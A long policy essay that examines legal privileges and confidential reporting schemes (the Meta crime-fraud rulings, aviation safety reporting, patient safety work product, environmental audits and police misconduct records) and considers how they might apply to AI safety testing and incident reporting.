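A company can lose the privilege when it uses a lawyer's advice to do wrong. This is clearest when the wrong is a recognised crime. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld an order to produce a chief executive's communications with a lawyer in a case where prosecutors had evidence that he had used the lawyer to evade his own company's financial controls. Advice about safety research is harder to classify, because lawyers legitimately help companies to avoid liability. Three courts have reached conflicting conclusions about the same four Meta documents.

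The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law over harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta handed over the four documents in discovery, but took them back in 2025 after the District's lawyers pointed out that the documents might contain legal advice. They date from November 2022 to July 2023 and record Meta researchers discussing what the company's lawyers had told them. Meta was already a defendant in nationwide federal litigation over young users when the documents were written.

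Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the documents privately and ruled on 23 October 2025. The District argued that Meta had waived the privilege when a senior executive publicly denied that the company buried unwelcome research. Williams disagreed because the executive had not revealed specific legal advice. The District also argued that Meta had described the documents too poorly to claim privilege. Williams rejected this too, noting that both sides seemed to accept that the documents contained privileged communications. As a result, nobody tested whether the lawyers had been giving business advice, the question that Gonzalez Rogers later raised about Sattizahn.

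Williams accepted the District's third argument, the crime-fraud exception. In the District of Columbia, the exception requires probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer to commit a crime or fraud and then misused the advice. Courts there also apply it to other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research while Meta was facing lawsuits on the same subject. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its liability. In a footnote, she said she was not deciding whether it had done so.

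Meta called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused on 5 January 2026, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the documents, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026). She also refused to let Meta appeal immediately and gave it until 12 January to produce the documents, according to *Judge Blocks Meta's Bid to Hide Key Documents* by Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents families suing Meta.

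On that same day, the federal court handling the nationwide litigation reached the opposite result. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes its reasoning at length. The federal judge agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, would not deserve protection. But Meta still had the versions of the research from before and after the legal advice, so anyone who obtained both could see what had changed. The two judges also described the documents differently:

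| Document | D.C. judge | Federal judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing research that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use it | Staff discussed changing part of a study proposal, but apparently did not make the change |
| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers because of lawsuits | Staff discussed redesigning the study with lawyers, but the disputed messages did not mention altering evidence |
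| 4 | Lawyers advised on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested edits to the slides, which did change, but Meta kept the earlier versions |

The federal ruling still helped the plaintiffs, because the judge ordered Meta to produce the many earlier versions it had not yet produced. The judge upheld the privilege only on that condition, as Yuan (2026) reported in *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case*. The plaintiffs could ask again if Meta failed to produce the versions, if the versions turned out not to exist, or if the four documents became public elsewhere.

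Three days later, a Los Angeles court handling similar lawsuits under California law also refused to apply the exception. It held that the privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs could criticise Meta for the research it did or did not publish, but could not use privileged communications to show why it made those choices.

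### Why the courts disagreed

The disagreement comes partly from differences in law and evidence. The federal judge applied Ninth Circuit law, which in civil cases generally requires proof that the exception more likely than not applies, a higher standard than probable cause. The federal judge also considered sworn statements in which Meta employees said lawyers had not told them to delete or alter research findings, while Williams declined to consider such evidence.

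They also disagreed about what counts as misconduct. The federal judge looked for lost evidence and found none, while Williams thought it was enough that lawyers had tried to obscure Meta's liability during a lawsuit. When Meta asked a higher court to overturn her ruling, the US Chamber of Commerce (the country's largest business federation) and NetChoice (a trade group for internet companies) attacked her reasoning.

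Lawyers constantly give advice that makes a company harder to sue, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). For example, they warn staff that an email could end up in court, or correct a draft that presents one employee's guess as the company's conclusion. If such advice counted as misconduct because it obscures liability, attorney-client privilege would protect very little of what company lawyers do. The brief quotes *Upjohn* on the need for predictability and warns that companies unsure of the privilege may consult lawyers less or censor themselves more.

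Williams had given a second reason in January, writing that the communications, if true, were direct evidence that Meta had defrauded consumers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice objected to this too, arguing that evidence of a fraud is not the same as advice that helped to commit it, and that plaintiffs could otherwise defeat the privilege just by alleging fraud. LCJ's *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, which summarises another brief supporting Meta, makes a similar case for a narrow exception.

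These objections are strong, because Williams did not identify any specific piece of evidence that Meta had lost or hidden from the court, and "obscuring liability" is too vague to separate wrongdoing from ordinary legal work. But some of the routine advice that the business groups defend can suppress safety warnings. Their brief cites a legal guide that recommends telling staff to "stop writing memos or correspondence regarding the dispute". An engineer who follows that advice may never write down a warning about the product, which would leave no document for a court to order the company to produce.

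The federal test has a related weakness, because comparing versions of a document shows what someone deleted but not what a cancelled or redesigned study would have found. Document 3 concerned a possible redesign. Under the Los Angeles ruling, a lawyer can advise a company not to study a danger, and the company can keep that advice secret as long as it preserves the research it already has. Outsiders might learn that the study never took place without learning that fear of lawsuits was the reason.

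Critics of Meta compare its lawyers with those who advised tobacco companies to suppress research on smoking. The After Babel essay *Meta's Legal Team Abandoned Its Ethical Duties* relies partly on Sattizahn's 2025 Senate testimony. He said that Meta's lawyers demanded the erasure of evidence that adults had propositioned children under ten in virtual reality. Erasing such evidence would be far more serious than editing a slide, but his allegation concerned different research, and none of the three courts found that Meta had destroyed evidence connected with the four documents.

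### What the July 2026 refusal decided

Meta asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the District's highest local court, for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court before a case ends. A party must usually show a "clear and indisputable" right to the writ. The court refused on 16 July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), it would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud.

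The refusal left Williams's two orders in force, so Meta could not use the privilege to withhold the four documents from the District. It did not establish that Williams was right, because mandamus requires a clearer error than an ordinary appeal does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) likewise describes the decision as a finding that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error".

The court also did not find that Meta committed fraud. It asked whether Meta could have used the advice to further a fraud, so it apparently did not need to decide the more controversial question of whether merely obscuring liability is enough for the exception to apply. Meta could still challenge Williams's orders on appeal at the end of the case, although by then the District would have read the documents. The decision does not bind the courts in California. In May 2026 the federal judge again refused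 to apply the exception, this time to lawyers' messages about a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce the original slides, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

Appeals courts sometimes grant mandamus in privilege disputes. In a lawsuit over Boeing's 737 MAX, the Fifth Circuit (2021) granted it to protect 34 documents that a trial judge had ordered Boeing to disclose under the crime-fraud exception. The court refused to protect 19 others because Boeing had not shown a clear right to withhold them.

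### A privilege for honest self-criticism

Attorney-client privilege gives companies a reason to involve lawyers in safety reviews that engineers could run better. Some companies have asked courts to recognise a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would cover an organisation's candid review of its own conduct whether or not a lawyer took part.

The idea of protecting internal reviews from disclosure comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). A patient's estate sued a hospital in Washington for malpractice after the patient died, and asked for the minutes of meetings at which doctors had reviewed the case. A federal judge refused, reasoning that patients benefit from honest reviews and that doctors would not criticise colleagues openly if their words could become evidence in a lawsuit. The estate could obtain the minutes only by showing an exceptional need for them. It could still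 investigate the treatment itself, and the judge thought other doctors' later comments on that treatment had little relevance.

A few courts extended this reasoning beyond medicine, such as to employers' reviews of their own hiring for racial bias. Most federal courts have since rejected the privilege or kept it narrow. Some protect opinions but not facts, or allow the privilege against private plaintiffs but not against government agencies. In 1990, the Supreme Court considered a related privilege and refused to let a university withhold confidential peer reviews from an agency investigating discrimination. The Court was reluctant to create a privilege that Congress had not provided and that would keep relevant evidence from investigators.

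The most useful decision for AI is *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), in which an injured seaman asked for the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit listed the conditions that supporters of a privilege for self-critical analysis usually propose. The document must contain an organisation's critical analysis of itself, and the organisation must have expected to keep it confidential and done so. The public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, and disclosure must threaten to reduce that flow.

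The cruise line did not meet the last condition. The court observed that companies already have good reasons to review safety, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits, and had long done so without a promise of secrecy. It distinguished these routine reviews from investigations after an accident, when companies may be more afraid of creating evidence.

Tests of an AI model before its release are more like the ship's safety committee than the hospital's review of a death. Under SB 53, fear of lawsuits would also not excuse large developers from running the tests that their published safety frameworks promise. But it could still make evaluators write less candidly. An evaluator who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read a report might record a test score but leave out the opinion that the model is unsafe to release. A privilege limited to opinions might encourage evaluators to write them down,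 but the opinion is often the safety warning itself, and the privilege would keep that warning from the people it concerns.

No proposal for a general privilege covering AI audits appears to have gained much support in the United States. The closest comes from cybersecurity, where Kosseff's *The Cybersecurity Privilege* (2016) proposes protecting companies' security reviews even when they are not done through lawyers. Congress has also created a narrow privilege for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, takes a different approach. It gives companies a defence against the state's penalties if they discover a violation through their own testing, including attempts to make a model misbehave. Companies can use this defence without keeping the test results secret, but it applies only to enforcement by the state, so people injured by the model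 can still use the results in lawsuits under other laws.

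## Confidential safety reporting in aviation, medicine and environmental law

Courts have mostly refused to protect organisations' self-criticism, but legislatures and regulators have been more willing. In several industries, staff or companies report errors and hazards, and in return the government keeps the reports confidential, reduces the penalties, or both.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

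In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

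The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that it would learn more if someone else collected the reports, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

Anyone in aviation can report an incident or a hazard to NASA on a form that has a strip for their name and contact details. Two analysts with experience in jobs such as flying or air traffic control read each report within three days (Hooey 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. It leaves the names in both kinds of report. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and alerts whoever can fix it.

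For all other reports, the analysts can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and mail it back, and NASA keeps no copy. They also delete the names of people and companies from the report and make details such as the date less precise.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof of having filed. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who broke a rule can use it to avoid a fine or a suspended licence if:

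- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The FAA can still record that a violation took place. It cannot use the report as evidence, but it can act on what it learns from other sources. The waiver therefore gives a pilot more reason to report an error that somebody else may have noticed than one that nobody saw.

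The waiver also covers mistakes, not deliberate decisions. Hooey, who directed the reporting system, stressed that it is not for whistleblowing. An airline employee who believes that managers are knowingly flying unsafe aircraft could send NASA a report, but NASA would remove the airline's name before publishing it.

### Programmes that airlines share with the regulator

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to both their employer and the FAA. A committee with one member from the company, one from the FAA and usually one from the union reviews each report. The members must all agree on whether to accept the report and what to do about it. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA member decides whether to accept the report.

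The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) says the FAA will take no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, provided the employee completes any retraining the committee asks for. The company generally cannot use the report to discipline the employee either, a protection the ASRS rules do not include. But the committee rejects reports of reckless or deliberate violations. If a report involves crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, both the FAA and the employer can use all of it as evidence.

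The committee can recommend that the airline fix a wider problem. If the airline refuses, the programme's database records the airline's reason, but federal law lets the FAA withhold ASAP information from the public.

### What the public can read

NASA has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976 and has issued about 8,150 alerts. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846, 69% of them from airline and private pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Anyone can search a selection of the reports online, with names removed.

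In March 2026 an Air Canada plane hit a fire truck on a runway at LaGuardia airport in New York, killing both pilots. *‘Please do something’* (Ellis and Hicken, 2026), a CNN article, found at least a dozen reports in NASA's database of hazards at LaGuardia from the previous two years. The headline quotes a pilot who had described a close call there the summer before. Outsiders could read these warnings only because NASA publishes them, but new reports can take months to appear, and the government has not necessarily verified them. Pilots also report near misses at many other airports, so a dozen reports do not prove that LaGuardia was unusually dangerous.

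### Warnings that the regulator received and did not act on

Confidential reporting cannot ensure that a hazard is fixed, as an earlier collision shows more clearly. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, pilots had filed 85 ASAP reports about close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes there from February 2020 to October 2024. After a near miss in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. The FAA did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation.

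The FAA also had radar data, and one of its systems automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near collisions, and those in the region that includes Washington did not normally check pilots' voluntary reports. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had several opportunities to identify the danger.

Other organisations could have acted but knew too little. The airline had no access to the radar data, and the Army did not take part in the national programme for sharing safety data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures after it found out.

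Confidentiality had helped bring the warnings to the FAA, but it gave nobody outside the agency the power to make it respond. The reporting programmes also did not remove fear within the FAA. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) lists fear of retaliation for raising safety issues among the NTSB's findings about the FAA's air traffic organisation.

### Medicine: peer review and patient safety work product

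Doctors have long reviewed each other's mistakes in private. Almost every American state now has a peer-review privilege, a statute that keeps the records of these reviews from patients who sue. According to AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, the information and legal proceedings these statutes cover vary significantly by state. Federal courts often decline to apply the statutes in cases under federal law.

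Congress added a national protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. To use it, a hospital works with a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects reports from many providers and looks for patterns. The U.S. Code defines "patient safety work product" to include reports, analyses and statements that could improve care and that a hospital prepares for such a body and sends to it. The term also covers the hospital's deliberations within its system for collecting and analysing these reports.

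Patients cannot obtain this material in discovery, and regulators cannot subpoena it. A criminal court can use it only after a judge has examined it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

The Act protects employees who report errors through the confidential route, but those who disclose confidential material outside it can be penalised. A hospital may not dismiss a nurse for reporting an error in good faith to a patient safety organisation. But a nurse who knowingly gives a newspaper the hospital's analysis of that error faces a penalty if the analysis identifies the hospital. The Act set this penalty at up to $10,000.

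Patients can still obtain their medical records and other original documents. A hospital cannot make an existing document secret by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation, just as it cannot do so by sending one to a lawyer. Protection depends mainly on why the document was created. The federal health department's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (HHS, 2016) gives the example of a list of staff who were present when a patient was harmed. The list can be protected if the hospital made it solely for a patient safety organisation, but not if the hospital made it to comply with staffing rules. In either case, witnesses can testify about what they saw.

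Courts have sometimes read the Act narrowly. In *Schlegel v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan*, a federal court refused to protect internal reports about problems in a kidney transplant programme, because Kaiser had neither written them for a patient safety organisation nor sent them to one. Faben (2024), a lawyer who defends health care providers, writes that Pennsylvania courts have applied the Act unevenly and quotes the view that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

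The sharpest conflict arose in Florida, where voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. The amendment overrode the state's peer-review privilege. Hospitals then argued that the federal Act overrode the amendment for any record they had collected for a patient safety organisation. Florida's Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), reasoning that Florida law already required hospitals to keep incident reports, so the reports were not the voluntary work that Congress had meant to protect. HHS had taken a similar position on records that a state requires. A state can therefore narrow the federal protection by requiring hospitals to keep more records.

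### Environmental audits: secrecy or lower penalties

In environmental law, some governments promised companies secrecy, while others promised only lower penalties. Starting with Oregon in 1993, many states created an environmental audit privilege, which lets a company check whether it is obeying environmental law and keep the results out of court. Supporters argued that regulators could not inspect every polluter and that companies would not look for violations if the results could be used against them. They often cited the brewer Coors, which studied its own air pollution, told Colorado that its emissions were much higher than anyone had thought, and received a fine of about $1 million.

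The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed broad audit privileges because they could hide evidence from investigators. States enforce much of federal environmental law on the EPA's behalf, but they need its approval to do so, and the agency used that requirement to press them to narrow their privileges. A few states, including Minnesota and New Jersey, reduced penalties without making audits secret.

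The EPA took that approach itself in its 1995 audit policy, which it revised in 2000. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, usually within 60 days, avoids the punitive part of the fine. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

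*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied which facilities reported their own violations under this policy. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that facilities that reported themselves went on to comply better. They had chosen to come forward, however, so some may have been planning to improve anyway.

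The case for secrecy is weaker. A 1998 survey of manufacturers by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that state environmental audit laws led companies to do more audits or disclose more. Researchers cannot read the privileged audits, so it is very hard to measure how many violations the privileges hid.

### Does confidentiality make people candid?

The number of reports is a poor measure of candour, though supporters of confidential reporting often cite it. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which helps smaller operators run ASAPs, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer or that people may have become less willing to report, but the count alone does not show which.

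Changes in the rules could provide better evidence of whether pilots need immunity to report. When the FAA narrowed pilots' immunity in 1979, critics told a House subcommittee that removing it would mean "a return to ignorance". But NASA now receives more than twice as many reports a month as its average over the past 50 years. This suggests that pilots do not need complete immunity, but air traffic has also grown, online forms have made reporting easier, and airlines now forward copies of their ASAP reports to NASA.

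A stronger test compares what people reported with an independent record of what happened. Radar showed helicopters on the two main routes near Reagan National passing within 500 feet of an aeroplane about 67 times a year. Pilots filed about 18 ASAP reports a year of close calls there. Some pilots used other reporting systems and some may never have seen the other aircraft, but the reports clearly understated the problem.

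Confidential reporting works less well in hospitals. In 2012 the health department's inspector general compared medical records with hospitals' internal incident reports and found that staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the unreported cases, staff hadn't realized they should report the event, so stronger confidentiality would do little to get such events reported.

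Some evidence also suggests that openness costs hospitals less than they fear. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the rate of new lawsuits against the University of Michigan's health system fell by more than half after it began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

Confidentiality may still be useful. Few pilots would describe their own errors to an agency that could suspend them for it, and NASA removes that risk while still publishing many of the reports. But the measured benefits come mainly from lower penalties combined with a real chance of being caught. There is little evidence that hiding reports from the public makes people much more candid, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents its system has prevented.

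### Proposals for AI

AI companies already share some warnings with each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. In 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, started a scheme for sharing anonymised reports of AI incidents. Neither body can give participants legal immunity.

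Some AI policy researchers want the government to receive such warnings before the public does. In 2024 they proposed that Congress appoint a coordinator to collect evidence of dangerous AI capabilities from companies and independent researchers, through both voluntary and compulsory reports. If a company found that a new model could break into the software that runs power stations, it would tell the coordinator, which would alert the agencies able to protect the stations. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers commonly report a flaw privately so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

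Hooey's list of the features that make ASRS work includes independence, immunity, confidentiality, expert analysis and a public database. AI would find several of these hard to copy:

| What aviation has | Why it is harder in AI |
|---|---|
| A regulator that can waive the penalty a reporter fears | AI engineers need no licence, and mostly fear their employer |
| Thousands of similar reports, which help to hide each reporter | Few companies build frontier models, so technical details can reveal the source |
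| A standard way to classify incidents | Experts do not agree on what counts as a dangerous capability |
| A public database | Describing a dangerous capability may help someone to misuse it |

The lack of agreed definitions would matter more once the law attached consequences to reporting. Companies afraid of liability might send the coordinator everything, while others might stay silent because they could not tell whether the law protected their reports.

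The first row of the table probably describes the largest obstacle. The FAA can promise a pilot something valuable because it controls the pilot's licence. A similar promise to an AI evaluator would have to bind the company, as ASAP binds airlines, and protect the evaluator's job, shares and visa.

Even then, a system modelled on ASRS would suit some warnings much better than others. It could work well for an engineer who accidentally gave a model access to the wrong computer, since other companies could learn from the mistake without knowing who made it. It would do little for an evaluator whose managers have read the test results and decided to release the model anyway, since outsiders could not respond to that decision without knowing which company had made it.

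## Police internal investigations and access to misconduct records

A police department can order its officers to answer questions about a complaint, so unlike pilots, they often cannot choose whether to report their own errors. American police departments therefore hold detailed records of their officers' misconduct, and for decades some state laws kept most of those records from the public.

### How a department handles a complaint

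A complaint can come from a member of the public, a supervisor or another officer. Procedures vary, but in most large departments someone first records the complaint and decides how serious it is. Rudeness and other minor matters usually go to the accused officer's own supervisor. Allegations such as excessive force or dishonesty go to internal affairs, the unit that investigates the department's own staff. An investigator there collects reports and video, interviews the complainant and witnesses, and normally questions the accused officer last. The investigator then reaches one of four findings:

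- sustained: the officer broke a rule;
- not sustained: the evidence does not settle what happened;
- exonerated: the incident happened, but the officer acted within the rules; or
- unfounded: the incident did not happen.

The chief usually decides the punishment, and the officer can often appeal to an arbitrator. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that large departments had fired at least 1,881 officers for misconduct since 2006 and had to reinstate more than 450 of them.

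Police departments uphold few complaints from the public. In *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (2006), Hickman, a statistician at the Justice Department, counted 26,556 complaints about force at large American agencies in 2002, of which the agencies upheld about 8%. Outsiders need to read the file to tell whether a complaint failed because it was weak or because the investigation was. The low rate alone does not prove bias, since some complaints are false and many set one person's word against another's.

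Internal affairs investigators judge colleagues, and many later return to working alongside them. Investigators who report to the accused officer's commander may also have to expose that commander's poor supervision. Many departments avoid this by having internal affairs report directly to the chief, which helps less when the complaint concerns something the chief approved. Some cities use civilian investigators instead. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints about force and abuse of authority, but the police commissioner makes the final decision on punishment.

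### Ordering an officer to answer

In the 1960s New Jersey investigated police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets. Investigators told the officers that they could refuse to answer incriminating questions but could lose their jobs for refusing. The officers answered, and prosecutors used some of the answers to convict them of conspiracy. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the convictions in *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967). It held that the threat of dismissal had made the statements involuntary, so prosecutors could not use them in a criminal case.

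A department can still demand answers for its own purposes. The Court explained the limits a year later in *Gardner v. Broderick* and a related case about New York sanitation workers. A city cannot dismiss employees for refusing to give up their immunity from prosecution, but it can dismiss them for refusing to answer narrow questions about their work, as long as prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. The rule therefore protects public employees generally. McGuinness, in *Fifth Amendment Protection for Public Employees*, describes it as a form of "use immunity" and notes that courts disagree about whether the employer must explain it to the employee first.

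The department can use the answers to discipline the officer, and someone suing the officer may be able to obtain them. The immunity does not cover lying in the interview.

This arrangement gives departments a fuller account of what happened, but it can endanger a prosecution. Prosecutors who have seen compelled answers may have to prove that their evidence came from somewhere else. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed charges against guards from the security contractor Blackwater over the killing of Iraqi civilians in Baghdad, because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards gave the State Department under threat of losing their jobs. An appeals court revived the case in 2011. To avoid this, departments often postpone the compelled interview until prosecutors have decided whether to bring charges, which can delay discipline for months or years.

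Employees of private companies generally have no such immunity, because the constitutional right against self-incrimination restrains only the government. An AI company can order an engineer to explain why a dangerous model was released, dismiss the engineer for refusing, and pass any answers to prosecutors, who can usually use them. The engineer therefore has more reason than a police officer to stay silent. This may change if the government is directing the company's investigation. In 2019 a federal judge in New York applied *Garrity* to a Deutsche Bank trader's interviews with the bank's lawyers, finding that prosecutors had in effect outsourced their investigation to the bank.

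### How federal courts weigh police secrecy

People who sue the police for violating their civil rights often ask for the internal affairs file. Departments object that officers and witnesses will speak less openly if outsiders can read what they said. Hospitals make a similar argument about reviews of medical errors. Federal judges in these civil rights cases apply federal privilege law, even if a state statute makes the file confidential, and weigh the department's reasons for secrecy against the plaintiff's need for the file.

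Judges deciding whether to order disclosure usually use the ten considerations listed in *Frankenhauser v. Rizzo* (1973), a suit against Philadelphia officials. Some concern the harm from disclosure, such as whether it would deter citizens from giving the police information or discourage the department from evaluating itself. Others concern the plaintiff, such as whether the suit is serious, how important the file is to the case and whether the same information is available elsewhere. Judges also consider whether the police have finished investigating and whether the file contains facts or opinions.

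*Kelly v. City of San Jose* (1987) made secrecy harder to defend. The magistrate judge decided that courts weighing secrecy against disclosure should start moderately in favour of disclosure, because civil rights laws exist to hold officials to account. To withhold a file, a department must provide a sworn statement from a responsible official who has personally reviewed it. The official must identify the interests at risk and explain what harm would follow even if a protective order limited who could read the file; a general claim that secrecy promotes candour is not enough.

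In *King v. Conde* (1988), Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, questioned that claim. He thought fear of disclosure was more likely to make officers candid, since they would know that somebody might check their accounts. This was mostly a guess, as was the departments' opposite prediction. His reasoning about privacy was stronger. He gave officers' privacy limited weight because the files concerned how they did a public job, and a court could remove home addresses and family details.

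These decisions help people who have already sued. If the judge also issues a protective order, the officer's neighbours and other people the officer has hurt may never learn of a long record of violence.

### New York's section 50-a

New York passed section 50-a of its Civil Rights Law in 1976, largely to stop defence lawyers from searching officers' files for unproven complaints to use in cross-examination. The law kept personnel records used to evaluate police officers confidential unless the officer consented or a judge ordered their release. Lawmakers later extended it to other uniformed workers, including firefighters.

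The courts read the law broadly. In 1999 the state's highest court let the city of Schenectady withhold disciplinary records about off-duty officers who had thrown eggs at a civilian's car. The law also shielded the disciplinary record of Daniel Pantaleo, the New York City officer who put Eric Garner in a fatal chokehold in 2014. New York City fought in court to keep the record secret, but an employee of the civilian board leaked it to a news site in 2017 and resigned. The record showed that the board had substantiated four allegations against Pantaleo before Garner's death.

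New York repealed section 50-a in June 2020, less than three weeks after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd. The state's ordinary freedom of information law now covers misconduct records. Agencies must remove details such as home addresses and medical histories, and may remove records of minor breaches of internal rules that do not involve the public.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) soon published large sets of complaints from the civilian board. ProPublica listed about 4,000 serving officers who each had at least one substantiated allegation. The NYCLU's set contained roughly 324,000 complaint records going back to 1985, and the group reported that fewer than 3% had led to a penalty. Readers could use the data to find officers with many similar complaints, even if investigators had been unable to prove any of them.

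Unions for police, firefighters and prison officers sued to stop the releases. They argued that unproven accusations would ruin reputations and careers and expose officers to attack, and that some officers had settled disciplinary cases expecting confidentiality. A federal appeals court largely rejected these arguments in 2021. It noted that many other states already released similar records and that there was no evidence this had put officers in more danger.

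The unions' argument about unproven complaints is stronger than their argument about safety. A reader who sees ten complaints may assume some are true, but officers in busy units attract more complaints, including false ones. ProPublica partly accepted this concern and left out allegations that investigators had found to be false. Publishing the outcome beside each complaint also helps. Withholding every complaint that a department did not sustain would go too far, because it would hide the department's worst investigations along with the false accusations.

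In February 2025, New York's highest court ruled in a case that the NYCLU brought against Rochester that agencies cannot withhold all unsubstantiated complaints as a category. They must consider each record and remove only what would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy. In a separate case, the court held that the repeal of section 50-a also opened records made while it was in force. Agencies can still redact heavily or respond slowly, and a requester who objects may have to sue.

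### From Pitchess motions to SB 1421

California's rules began with *Pitchess v. Superior Court* (1974). A criminal defendant who said he had fought sheriff's deputies in self-defence asked for their records of violence, and the state's Supreme Court granted him access. Los Angeles responded to such requests by shredding several tons of old complaint files. In 1978 the legislature required departments to keep complaints for at least five years but also made them confidential.

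Since then a party who wants an officer's file has had to make a "Pitchess motion". The party describes how the officer may plausibly have misbehaved in the present case and explains why the file matters. If the judge agrees, the department brings potentially relevant records for the judge to read privately. Often the party gets only the names and contact details of earlier complainants and witnesses, generally from the previous five years. The party may use them only in that case, so the next defendant has to make a new motion.

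The public had no equivalent procedure. In 2006 the California Supreme Court extended the secrecy to records of officers' disciplinary appeals before a civil service commission. California became one of the most secretive states until two statutes, SB 1421 and SB 16, opened several kinds of record:

| Subject of the record | Open since | Must the department have sustained the allegation? |
|---|---|---|
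| Firing a gun at a person | 2019 | No |
| Force that caused death or great bodily injury | 2019 | No |
| Sexual assault on a member of the public | 2019 | Yes |
| Dishonesty in reporting or investigating a crime or misconduct | 2019 | Yes |
| Other unreasonable force, or failure to stop it | 2022 | Yes |
| Unlawful arrest or search | 2022 | Yes |
| Prejudice or discrimination | 2022 | Yes |

Weeks before SB 1421 took effect, the city of Inglewood approved the destruction of records of more than 100 police shootings and other incidents. Unions elsewhere argued in court that the new law should not apply to files made before 2019 because officers had relied on the old one. Appeals courts rejected this argument because the statute regulates what departments disclose now.

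Newsrooms across California pooled their requests for police records. By 2025 they and their university partners had put about 1.5 million pages from nearly 12,000 cases online. Journalists used the files to find patterns, such as in Bakersfield, where police had broken the bones of 31 people in four years.

The main weakness, shown in the table's last column, is that for most kinds of misconduct, a department that clears its officer also keeps the file closed. SB 16 deals with one way around the law by covering officers who resign before an investigation ends. But in 2024 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that at least 163 California agencies had signed "clean-record agreements" to hide or rewrite the reasons for an officer's departure. The reporters identified 297 officers with such agreements, some of whom later worked for other police forces.

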